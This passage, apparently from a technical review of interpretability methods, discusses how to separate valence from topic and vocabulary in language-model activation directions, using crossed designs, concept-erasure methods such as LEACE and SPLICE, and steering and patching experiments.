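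Longer edits can have the same weakness. When Kaushik and colleagues' workers made negative reviews positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and those they added most often included "great", "good" and "best". After training on the original and revised reviews together, the word-counting classifier scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the revisions. The edits had broken the link between genre and label, but approving and disapproving words still predicted the label well.

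### Crossing topic, valence and vocabulary

In a crossed design, every topic appears with every valence, and each valence appears in several vocabularies. The sentences below illustrate one.

| Topic | Good news | Bad news | Good news, other words | Bad news, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | The biopsy was negative. | The biopsy was positive. | The lump is harmless. | The cancer has come back. |
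| Job interview | Their feedback was negative about everyone but me. | Their feedback was positive about everyone but me. | I start on Monday. | They chose someone else. |
| Job reference | The reference was positive. | The reference was negative. | My old boss praised me. | My old boss called me lazy. |
| Debts | My debts have not grown. | My debts have grown. | I owe the bank nothing now. | The bailiffs came this morning. |
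| Savings | My savings have grown. | My savings have not grown. | I can afford the deposit. | There is no money for the deposit. |

The word "positive" is good news in a job reference but bad news in a biopsy result. Similarly, "not" makes the sentence about debts good and the sentence about savings bad. Each word predicts valence perfectly within one topic, but neither predicts it across both topics.

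The biopsy and reference sentences show how the design removes the word. Let $t_b$ and $t_r$ be the contributions of the two topics, and $w_p$ and $w_n$ those of "positive" and "negative". The average for the two good sentences minus the average for the two bad ones is

$$\tfrac12\left[(t_b+w_n+a)+(t_r+w_p+a)\right]-\tfrac12\left[(t_b+w_p-a)+(t_r+w_n-a)\right]=2a.$$

Each topic and each word appears in one positive and one negative sentence, so the two groups differ only in valence. A linear classifier that counts single words can get at most three of these four sentences right, because the label depends on how the topic and the word combine.

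Ordinary text contains some cases of this kind. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared a method that reads model activations with a classifier trained on counts of words and word pairs. For sentiment, the activations gave an AUROC of 0.97 and the word counts 0.83. The paper attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", sarcasm and the scope of negation. For toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which have distinctive vocabulary, the word counts alone gave between 0.90 and 0.98.

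The cancellation assumes that the contributions simply add together. A model might instead respond to "biopsy was positive" as a stock phrase, and a probe trained on the four sentences could then memorise four phrases. The last two columns of the table guard against this, because an experimenter can train the probe on the first wording and test it on the second. The experimenter can also leave whole topics out of the training set. A real set of texts would need to match intensity too, since the return of a cancer is much worse than savings that haven't grown.

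### Keeman's vignettes without emotion words

Another way to control for vocabulary is to remove the words that name the variable. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman, a clinical psychologist, tested whether models respond to emotional situations or only to words like "devastated". Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes that convey emotion through events and behaviour alone. In one, a woman sits at a table set for two, across from a man's photograph and a small urn.

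There are four vignettes for each combination of eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance) and three topics. Grief, for instance, arises from a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Each vignette has a matched neutral text on the same topic, and the set also includes 80 crowdsourced texts that do contain emotion words, for comparison. Keeman ran all of these texts through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

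Linear probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model. They reached that level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. To test whether the probes were detecting vivid writing instead of emotion, Keeman wrote 24 detailed but unemotional descriptions of subjects such as printing presses and tidal flats. In the 1-billion-parameter instruction-trained model, the probe classified none of these as emotional, assigning that label an average probability of 0.04.

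Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. The table gives the AUROC for this task, and for probes trained on one kind of text and tested on the other.

| Model | Naming, with emotion words | Naming, without | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-trained | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
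| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Keeman concludes that models have two separable mechanisms, one that detects emotional significance without emotion words and another that identifies the emotion and partly depends on those words. The scores are all far above chance, although the 12.5% Keeman cites as chance applies to accuracy, not AUROC. The transfer results are good evidence that the probes use more than emotion words, because a probe trained on the vignettes had no such words to learn from. The drop in naming the emotion is harder to attribute to vocabulary, since the two sets also differ in source and style.

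None of these scores measures valence directly. The detection probe groups ecstasy and grief together against neutral texts, so it could succeed by tracking arousal or how much is at stake. The naming probe must separate ecstasy from grief, but it may use any feature that differs between them. A test of valence would compare the positive emotions with the negative ones within each topic.

#### Topic or emotion?

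A text without emotion words can still reveal the emotion through its setting. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that some internal features of a Llama model represented scenes, although a probe had picked them out as representing particular emotions. The feature labeled excitement made the words "festival", "concert" and "camping" more likely, and the one labeled confusion did the same for "street" and "sidewalk".

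Keeman's three topics allow a check for this. If a model encodes emotion, its activations for grief over a death should be more similar to those for grief over a lost career than to those for other emotions on related topics. Keeman tested this for eight emotions in six models, and none of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grief came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in the instruction-trained Llama 8B and 0.004 in the base Gemma. Keeman treats these two results as suggestive, but they are only weak evidence, because 48 tests would produce about 0.5 p-values below 0.01 on average by chance.

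The crossed design was sound in principle, but the set was too small to separate emotion from topic, so the failure isn't evidence that the models encode topic instead. Keeman estimates that the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed and would need about three times as many vignettes. In a related analysis, activations in four of the six models clustered more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed.

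#### Patching between the two kinds of text

Keeman also used activation patching at the position just before the model names the emotion. Patches between texts with emotion words succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases at the best layers, and patches between vignettes in 44.6% to 62.5%. The more informative test copied activations from a text with emotion words into a run on a vignette. This worked for 75% to 87.5% of patches on the eight pairs that shared an emotion, and for all 17 patches between texts with different emotions.

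Keeman interprets this as the transfer of a general signal that the text is emotional, after which the model identifies the emotion from the vignette itself. That interpretation depends on how success is defined, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In the method and the chart of results, success means a shift towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a patch from a rage text into a grief vignette succeeded if the model moved towards "rage", so the patch carried the specific emotion, contrary to Keeman's conclusion. The discussion instead implies that the model became better at naming grief. If so, the experiment still needs a comparison with patches from neutral texts to show that the source's emotional content caused the improvement. The patches also came from just before the answer, so in later layers they may have carried little more than the word the model was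 about to produce.

#### How much could the words alone predict?

To show that the wording of the vignettes did not reveal their emotion, Keeman checked them against short word lists, with 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions and about 35 positive and 35 negative terms. Most vignettes contained none of the listed emotion words and at most one of the positive or negative terms. Words outside the lists could still reveal the emotion. The fair comparison is a text-only classifier trained on the same vignettes, which could learn that "urn" or "untouched" indicates an emotional text.

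A classifier trained on word counts can be nearly as accurate as a probe. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described, while a word-count classifier trained on the same texts was 54.6% accurate. Chance was 10%, so vocabulary alone could account for about five-sixths of the probe's accuracy above chance.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) expanded the materials to 480 texts, including 192 emotional vignettes with matched neutral versions. VADER, a standard sentiment scorer based on a fixed word list, rated the emotional vignettes as more negative than the neutral texts. The reported statistics correspond to an AUROC of about 0.69 for distinguishing the two groups, without any training on these texts. Keeman replies that the words responsible, such as "died" and "wrong", describe situations and do not name emotions.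 VADER's scores also contradicted the intended valence for six of the eight emotions, with amazement scored as negative and rage as slightly positive.

This last point would help a probe that had to tell good from bad, because word valence and situation valence would predict different answers. It doesn't help the detection probe, which only has to tell emotional texts from neutral ones. Keeman also ran an emotion classifier trained on ordinary emotional text. It rated the vignettes as more emotional than their neutral versions, but named the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, below chance. The classifier transferred poorly to the vignettes, but this doesn't show how well one trained on them would do.

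One of the published pairs shows how hard matching is. In the emotional version, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and the man updates a spreadsheet. Both versions include the same family, papers and phone, and they are almost equal in length, at 82 and 81 words. But the emotional version has eight sentences, several of them fragments or very short, while the neutral one has six longer sentences. Growth of four percent is also mildly good news rather than neutral. The vivid descriptions of machinery and landscapes make style a less likely explanation only if they also use fragments and short sentences.

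The larger set uses six topics because Keeman now thinks that three or fewer cannot cleanly separate a representation of emotion from a representation of topic. One author still wrote all the vignettes, so a habit in how that author writes dramatic scenes would appear in every emotional text. Keeman plans a replication with several clinicians.

### Changing only a number

A smaller edit leaves less room for an author's style. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used templates in which changing one number changes the meaning of an event. One was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The topic and grammar stay the same, and the edit adds no emotion words.

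Sofroniew and colleagues applied these templates to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using directions for 171 emotion words. To find the directions, they used a crossed design in which the model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. When they varied the number in the templates, the readings along the emotion directions changed with the seriousness of the situation. They conclude that the directions track the meaning of the prompt rather than surface patterns in its words or numbers.

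The templates are better evidence against a word-based explanation than the 12 prompts the same researchers wrote to imply an emotion without naming it. Those prompts also produced the expected readings, but each had its own subject, such as an eviction notice for desperation or a dead dog for sadness, so detecting the subject alone could have produced the same readings.

Even the Tylenol template changes more than valence. A dangerous dose turns a remark about back pain into a medical emergency, which changes the topic, raises arousal and calls for a different reply. The researchers measured the activation immediately before the reply began, so it may already reflect preparation for a warning. Using the same numbers where they make no difference, as in an order number, would test for a response to large numbers as such. Adding templates in which a larger number is better news, such as "I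 have {X} dollars left until payday", would reverse the relation between size and valence.

### What matching cannot exclude

Editing a text leaves traces that a model can detect. The language model BERT, when trained to tell Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews from the originals, was right 77.3% of the time. These traces were little help in telling positive reviews from negative ones, because the originals were split evenly between the two and so both labels included revised texts. But in Keeman's larger set, each neutral text is a rewritten version of an emotional one, so any trace of rewriting also marks the text as neutral. Writing the neutral version first in half the pairs would avoid this.

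Editors may also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that several features of a text can indicate its label, but workers who follow simple editing patterns change only a few of them. If most editors swap adjectives, a direction computed from their pairs may capture evaluative adjectives and miss valence that comes from the events described.

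A language model can edit many texts with little effort, but it also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change only one other property. They therefore rewrite each text twice, for example turning a positive review negative and then positive again, and compare the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. To test the method, they added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how the first letter affected the scores of a model that rates text quality. The true effect should be close to zero. With a single rewrite, the measured effect grew with the number of errors, while with the double rewrite it stayed near zero.

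Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effects simply add to those of the intended change. The first condition is doubtful for valence, because a model asked to turn good news into bad might add a consoling sentence that it would not add when turning bad news into good. Rewriting twice would not remove that difference.

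Variables that change with valence in any natural text are the hardest to exclude. When "accepted" becomes "rejected", the speaker also fails to get something they wanted, and a sensible listener would reply differently. More pairs of this kind, however carefully written, can't separate these variables from valence. Some can be separated in unusual texts, such as one in which a person gets exactly what they wanted and it ruins them. If a variable changes with valence in every possible text, the two predict the same activations for every sentence, so no choice of sentences can show which of them the model represents.

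## Can topic be removed from a direction?

Researchers can't always get balanced texts, and even a balanced set may contain an unlabelled topic. A direction found from such texts mixes valence with topic, and they can use several methods to try to remove the topic afterwards. How well these methods work depends largely on whether the sample includes enough texts that break the usual link between topic and valence, such as accounts of happy funerals.

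### Weddings and funerals in two dimensions

In the earlier sample, 80 of the 100 positive texts are about weddings and 80 of the 100 negative texts are about funerals. Suppose the model represents both variables, each on its own axis, so that an activation is a pair of numbers, (topic, valence). Topic is 3 for weddings and −3 for funerals, and valence is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative texts.

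The positive texts have an average topic of $0.8\times 3+0.2\times(-3)=1.8$, and the negative texts average −1.8. The difference of means is

$$(1.8,\,1)-(-1.8,\,-1)=(3.6,\,2).$$

This "valence direction" has a cosine of $2/\sqrt{3.6^2+2^2}\approx 0.49$ with the valence axis, an angle of about 61 degrees, and a cosine of 0.87 with the topic axis, so it points mostly along topic. The table gives the reading of each kind of text along this direction and along the direction a balanced sample would give.

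| Text | Activation | Reading along (3.6, 2) | Reading along (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy wedding | (3, 1) | 12.8 | 2 |
| Happy funeral | (−3, 1) | −8.8 | 2 |
| Sad wedding | (3, −1) | 8.8 | −2 |
| Sad funeral | (−3, −1) | −12.8 | −2 |

The skewed direction scores a happy text about a funeral as strongly negative. It classifies 80% of the sample correctly, just as a wedding detector would, even though this model represents valence perfectly. A much smaller skew would cause the same error. Because topic varies three times as much as valence here, happy texts about funerals score negative once more than about 56% of the positive texts are about weddings and the same share of the negative texts are about funerals.

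With 50 weddings and 50 funerals in each group, topic averages zero in both and the difference of means is (0, 2). A researcher who knows the topic of every text can get the same result from the skewed sample by subtracting the mean for sad weddings from the mean for happy weddings, doing the same for funerals, and averaging the two differences.

### How Anthropic's researchers extracted Claude's emotion vectors

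Sofroniew and colleagues used both balancing and later removal to find emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also steered the model with them. To balance topics, their stories covered every pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, with 12 stories per pairing, or about 205,000 in all. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens from the 50th onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then. They then subtracted the mean across emotions from each emotion's average, which cancelled the assigned topics because every emotion had the same ones.

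Features unrelated to emotion still sometimes influenced the readings, so the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components of those activations, the directions of greatest variation. They then removed from each emotion vector the top components that together explained 50% of the variance. This reduced fluctuation from token to token, but their qualitative findings also held without this step. The vectors responded most strongly to the parts of a story that express an emotion or let a reader infer it. The researchers take this as a sign that the vectors mainly represent emotion, but add that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

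One such confound could come from the events in the stories. If the assigned topic is a train journey, a grieving character may be travelling to a funeral and a happy one to a wedding, so the stories can differ in topic even though the assigned topics are balanced. The words that each vector makes more likely are slight evidence of this. For "desperate" they include "urgent", but also "bankrupt", which describes a situation.

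Removing neutral variation can't correct this. If $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the neutral components, the cleaned vector is

$$w' = w-\sum_i (u_i\cdot w)\,u_i .$$

Suppose the neutral transcripts are about recipes and spreadsheets. They vary in style, but none mentions a wedding or a funeral. If style is added to the example as a third axis, the difference of means might be (3.6, 2, 1.5). The projection removes the 1.5 because the neutral texts vary in style. It leaves the 3.6 because they don't vary along the wedding–funeral axis, so no component points that way. A topic that comes up only occasionally in the neutral texts may also remain, in the half of the variance that the researchers left in place. Neutral texts about both events, such as "The ceremony starts at two", would help, but they would have to be truly neutral, since any variation in their valence could lead the projection to remove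 valence too.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tried to keep topic out of the directions from the start. They used neutral sentences that had each been rewritten in several emotions, so that the versions would differ mainly in emotion, and took the leading directions of variation as an emotion space. This holds the original content roughly fixed, but a rewriter may still change the topic, for example by adding a death to make a sentence sad.

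### Erasing a concept from the activations

Concept erasure changes the activations themselves. To erase topic, the researcher labels each text by topic and transforms the activations until a linear classifier can no longer predict the label from them.

Iterative nullspace projection does this one direction at a time. The researcher trains a linear probe for topic, with weights $w$, and subtracts from every activation the part that the probe reads:

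$$h \leftarrow h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

After the researcher removes the direction that a topic probe uses, that probe gives every text the same score. A new probe may still predict topic from another direction, so the researcher keeps training probes and removing their directions until new probes do no better than guessing.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the model's activations and measuring how much the word predictions got worse. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

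The test's weakness is that the projection may remove more than the property. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment for parts of speech and found that 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, while its own method, also called LEACE, deleted 17. The damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6 with nullspace projection and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method changed the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

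LEACE rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the label. The method reaches that state in three steps:

1. It centres and whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and without correlation.
2. It removes the directions along which the whitened activations covary with the label. With two classes there is only one.
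3. It reverses the whitening.

LEACE changes the activations less, on average, than any other linear transformation that achieves this. To check that the effect comes from the concept, Belrose and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while erasing parts of speech at every layer with LEACE raised it to 1.73. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues note that using only the older method would have overstated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

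### What erasure does to a correlated variable

If weddings are scored 1 and funerals −1, the covariance between the activations and this label in the skewed sample is (3, 0.6). The 3 comes from topic and the 0.6 from valence, since weddings in the sample have an average valence of 0.6 and funerals −0.6. Making the average activations for weddings and funerals equal therefore requires changing valence as well as topic.

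LEACE sets the topic coordinate to zero and subtracts from each text's valence the average for its topic. Happy weddings move from 1 to 0.4 and happy funerals from 1 to 1.6, while sad funerals move from −1 to −0.4 and sad weddings from −1 to −1.6. The difference of means is now (0, 1.28), which points exactly along valence, so erasure has removed topic from the direction. However, the difference in valence has shrunk by 36%, from 2 to 1.28. Erasure damages the activations more than the direction. Happy weddings and sad funerals, which make up 80% of the sample, now differ by only 0.8 in valence instead of 2 and no longer differ in the topic coordinate, so with realistic noise a classifier would often confuse them. Topic can also still be identified among texts of the same valence, since the happy texts at 1.6 are all funerals.

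*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a test can be badly misleading if it erases topic and lets the model continue from the erased activations. Even if topic has its own axis that predicts the topic label perfectly, a probe for topic may put some weight on valence. This happens when valence predicts topic among the texts closest to the probe's boundary, because the extra weight then separates the two topics by a wider margin. Projecting out this probe's direction mixes topic and valence, and later rounds of probing and projection can't undo the mixing. With enough rounds, the method can destroy all the information in the activations.

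Their experiments began with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so correct removal should not have affected them. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Nullspace projection reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the presence of these words correlated with the label. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the concept correlated with the label.

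Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues set the two labels to agree in 80% of texts, as topic and valence do in the wedding sample. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, the classifier depended more on the unwanted concept than it had at the start. Someone using amnesic probing would have taken the drop as proof that the original classifier used the concept. Similarly, if a model's replies became less sympathetic after someone erased topic, the cause could be damage to valence.

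### Methods that try to preserve valence

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose topic and valence correlate, and a transformation hides topic from linear classifiers over the whole sample. If valence is still linearly readable from the activations, then topic must remain linearly readable among texts of the same valence. Nonlinear erasers face a similar limit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, and acknowledges that without this assumption it may be impossible to erase the concept completely and preserve the rest perfectly.

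He and colleagues therefore change the target. They split the covariance with topic into a part that arises within each valence and a part that arises only because valence and topic correlate. In the example the split is

$$(3,\,0.6)=(1.92,\,0)+(1.08,\,0.6),$$

and their method, TC-LEACE, removes only the first part. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, using activations from image models. The variable to keep was a collapsed lung and the one to remove was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A linear probe for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original activations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. After LEACE, the treated cases became harder to detect than the untreated ones, just as happy weddings moved closer to zero.

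The method needs labels for both variables and enough cases with unusual combinations of the two. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes on photographs of faces, and the method improved on LEACE only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which removes all covariance with the unwanted concept while keeping covariance with a chosen label exactly the same. The table shows all three methods applied to the wedding sample.

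| Text | Original | LEACE | SPLICE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy wedding | (3, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (1.1, 0.6) | (1.8, 1) |
| Happy funeral | (−3, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (4.5, 2.5) | (1.8, 1) |
| Sad wedding | (3, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (−4.5, −2.5) | (−1.8, −1) |
| Sad funeral | (−3, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (−1.1, −0.6) | (−1.8, −1) |
| Difference of means | (3.6, 2) | (0, 1.28) | (3.6, 2) | (3.6, 2) |

TC-LEACE is the only method here that gives all happy texts the same activation, so a classifier can predict valence without any information about the event. But the difference of means is still (3.6, 2), and adding that vector to the original activations would add topic. SPLICE leaves the difference of means unchanged by design, because for two groups of equal size this difference is proportional to the covariance that the method preserves. Both methods preserve the ability to predict valence, but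 they would be poor tools for removing topic from a valence direction. Comparing happy and sad texts within each topic is simpler and gives (0, 2).

The SPLICE activations are also a stretched copy of the LEACE ones, with happy funerals four times as far from zero as happy weddings in both. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, a new linear classifier trained without regularization makes the same predictions after either method. The choice between the methods matters when the rest of the model stays fixed. In Llama 3 8B, they removed stereotypes about the gender of professions and tried to keep factual cues, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". A one-unit increase in the factual score originally multiplied the probability of "he" relative to "she" by 19.0. This factor fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLICE raised it from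 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving the covariance did not preserve the behaviour. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where researchers often look for valence.

### Finding a shared direction

Two methods from 2026 build the separation into the search for the direction. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, divide the training texts into contexts, which could be topics. Their method, CARE, learns one direction that all contexts share and, for each context, an extra direction perpendicular to it. For a text from context $z$, the prediction depends on

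$$w_0\cdot h + w_z^{\perp}\cdot h + b,$$

where $w_0$ is the shared direction, $w_z^{\perp}$ the extra one and $b$ a constant. The shared direction also works alone, without knowledge of the context.

Karlekar and colleagues tested it on samples at least as skewed as the wedding one. In training, the context predicted the label 95% of the time. They then tested each direction with that correlation kept, removed and reversed.

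| Concept and model | Method | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Ordinary linear probe | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | Difference of means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| | Ordinary linear probe | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

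For singular and plural, the difference of means behaves almost exactly like a detector of context. The shared direction does far better, but not in every case. For harmful requests in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 44.5% on the reversed sample, below chance. Adding the extra directions can also bring the confound back. In Gemma, this lowered accuracy on the reversed sample from 81.5% to 43.4%, probably because nearly all the training texts in each context had the same label.

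*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCS, a method that doesn't use topic labels. CCS compares texts for a target concept with texts for many other concepts. It keeps directions along which the target texts vary more than the others do, and projects the target texts' average onto them. The idea is that topic and style vary in every group, so the comparison filters them out.

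To test this, they planted a confound by drawing about 90% of the examples from one of five topic groups. Without the projection, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. With CCS, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543, which is 88% of the method's score on balanced texts. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

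The results aren't directly comparable, because the CARE figures measure how well a direction detects a concept and the CCS figures measure how well it steers the model. The methods also need different data. CARE requires a context label for each training text, so it can't correct for an unlabelled topic. CCS requires other groups that share the unwanted variation, and would treat a topic that occurs only with the target concept as part of that concept. It couldn't improve the direction in the wedding sample, because the happy and sad texts vary in exactly the same way. Adding a balanced group of neutral texts about both events would raise the direction's cosine with valence from 0.49 to about 0.80, if the method weighted target and comparison texts equally and kept one dimension.

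### What a low cosine leaves open

A low cosine between a valence direction and a topic direction is weak evidence that the model represents the two separately, partly because the cosine depends on the choice of geometry. Also, two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a low value is expected by chance.

The topic direction may be confounded with valence. In the wedding sample, the difference of means between weddings and funerals is (6, 1.2), which has a cosine of about 0.2 with the true valence axis. Requiring a cosine of zero would mean rejecting the true axis and choosing (−0.2, 1) instead. That direction gives happy weddings a reading of 0.4 and happy funerals 1.6, so its readings still depend on topic. Xenos and colleagues had a firmer basis for their cosine of 0.071 because they had planted the topic and also measured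 how the vector steered the model.

Even with the right directions, the angle between them doesn't show how their readings vary together. In the example, the topic and valence axes are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of 0.6 across the sample.

The angle between the axes also doesn't determine how later layers use the topic and valence coordinates. If the warmth of a reply depends on the sum of the two, raising either one by 1 makes the reply warmer by the same amount, even though the axes are perpendicular. Xenos and colleagues cite work on personality traits and other behaviours in which making directions perpendicular did not make their effects independent.

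## Does changing the direction change behaviour in the way valence should?

Researchers test how later layers use a direction by changing activations along it and comparing the output with that of an unmodified run. Suppose a direction carries valence, and a user writes "I heard back from my dream PhD program today". Shifting activations toward positive valence should make the model more likely to answer "yes" to "Is this good news?" and "no" to "Is this bad news?". The model should still say the message is about a PhD.

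### What each intervention tests

Let $w$ be a direction of length one, $h$ the activation for the text under study and $h'$ the activation for another text. The three main interventions on a direction are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{steering:}\quad & h+\alpha w\\
\text{ablation:}\quad & h-(w\cdot h)\,w\\
\text{patching along } w\text{:}\quad & h+(w\cdot h'-w\cdot h)\,w.
\end{aligned}$$

Steering adds a chosen amount to the reading along $w$, ablation sets the reading to zero, and patching replaces it with the reading from the other text.

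Steering tests sufficiency. If adding $w$ changes the model's reply from sympathy to congratulation, then a higher reading is enough to change the reply in that context. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on the reading, because the experimenter may have added far more of $w$ than any text would produce.

Ablation tests whether a model needs the reading to judge valence. If the model can no longer tell good news from bad without the reading, its judgement depended on it. If the model still performs well, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also represent valence along other directions, or normally inactive components may compensate. Zero can be an unusual value for the reading, so some researchers replace the reading with its average over many texts.

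Patching can test whether activations are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. Copying activations from the "accepted" sentence into a run on a neutral one tests whether they are sufficient to produce congratulation. Copying neutral activations into the "accepted" run tests whether the original activations are necessary for it. The copied activations come from real text, so they are less likely to be extreme than those produced by adding a large steering vector, but their combination with the rest of the run's activations may still be one that no text produces.

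The result also depends on how much the experimenter copies. If two texts have the same number of tokens, the experimenter can replace the whole activation at every position of one layer with the source text's activations. Later layers have no other input, so the model continues exactly as it did on the source text. The effect is 100% at any layer, so it doesn't show where or how the model represents valence. Copying only the last position is more informative in the middle layers, but at the final layer it also reproduces the source prediction, which depends on that activation alone.

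### A sentiment direction in small models

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied all three interventions to sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative about its subject, in an early study called *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. To find the sentiment direction, they wrote template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", varying only the adjective and the verb. They tried five methods of finding the direction, which gave similar results. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

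They then patched along each direction between positive and negative reviews and counted how often the model's prediction flipped. The table shows the best result across layers for Pythia 1.4B. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences about films.

| How the direction was found | Flips, template reviews | Flips, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
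| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search trains a direction to have the largest possible effect when patched, so its lead is unsurprising. The simpler directions flipped far fewer of the real reviews, but still many more than a random direction did.

Tigges and colleagues tested ablation on reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly. When they removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy above chance. The logit difference, which measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the wrong one, shrank by 71%. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

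About half of the lost accuracy came from commas, since ablating the direction at commas alone reduced accuracy by 18%. In another test, the model was given a text in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and it had to predict how one of them felt about an invitation. Patching the phrase about parties without its comma reduced the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must have gathered information there from earlier words. This makes it less likely that the direction matters only where an emotive word appears, although a comma could also store a record that "hates" came before it.

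Topic is a poor explanation for the review results because every text was about a film. But a review that calls a film terrible expresses both negative valence and disapproval, so these experiments can't separate valence from approval. They also don't show that the direction would work on news about a PhD. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component that several more specific directions share.

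### What Claude prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors influence the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful tasks to unsafe ones, and asked the model which of two it would prefer, (A) or (B). They paired each activity with every other in both orders, giving 4,032 pairs. From the model's choices they computed an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

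The researchers asked how Claude would feel about each activity and took readings along the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors on the words describing the activity. The activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" reading and −0.74 with the "hostile" reading.

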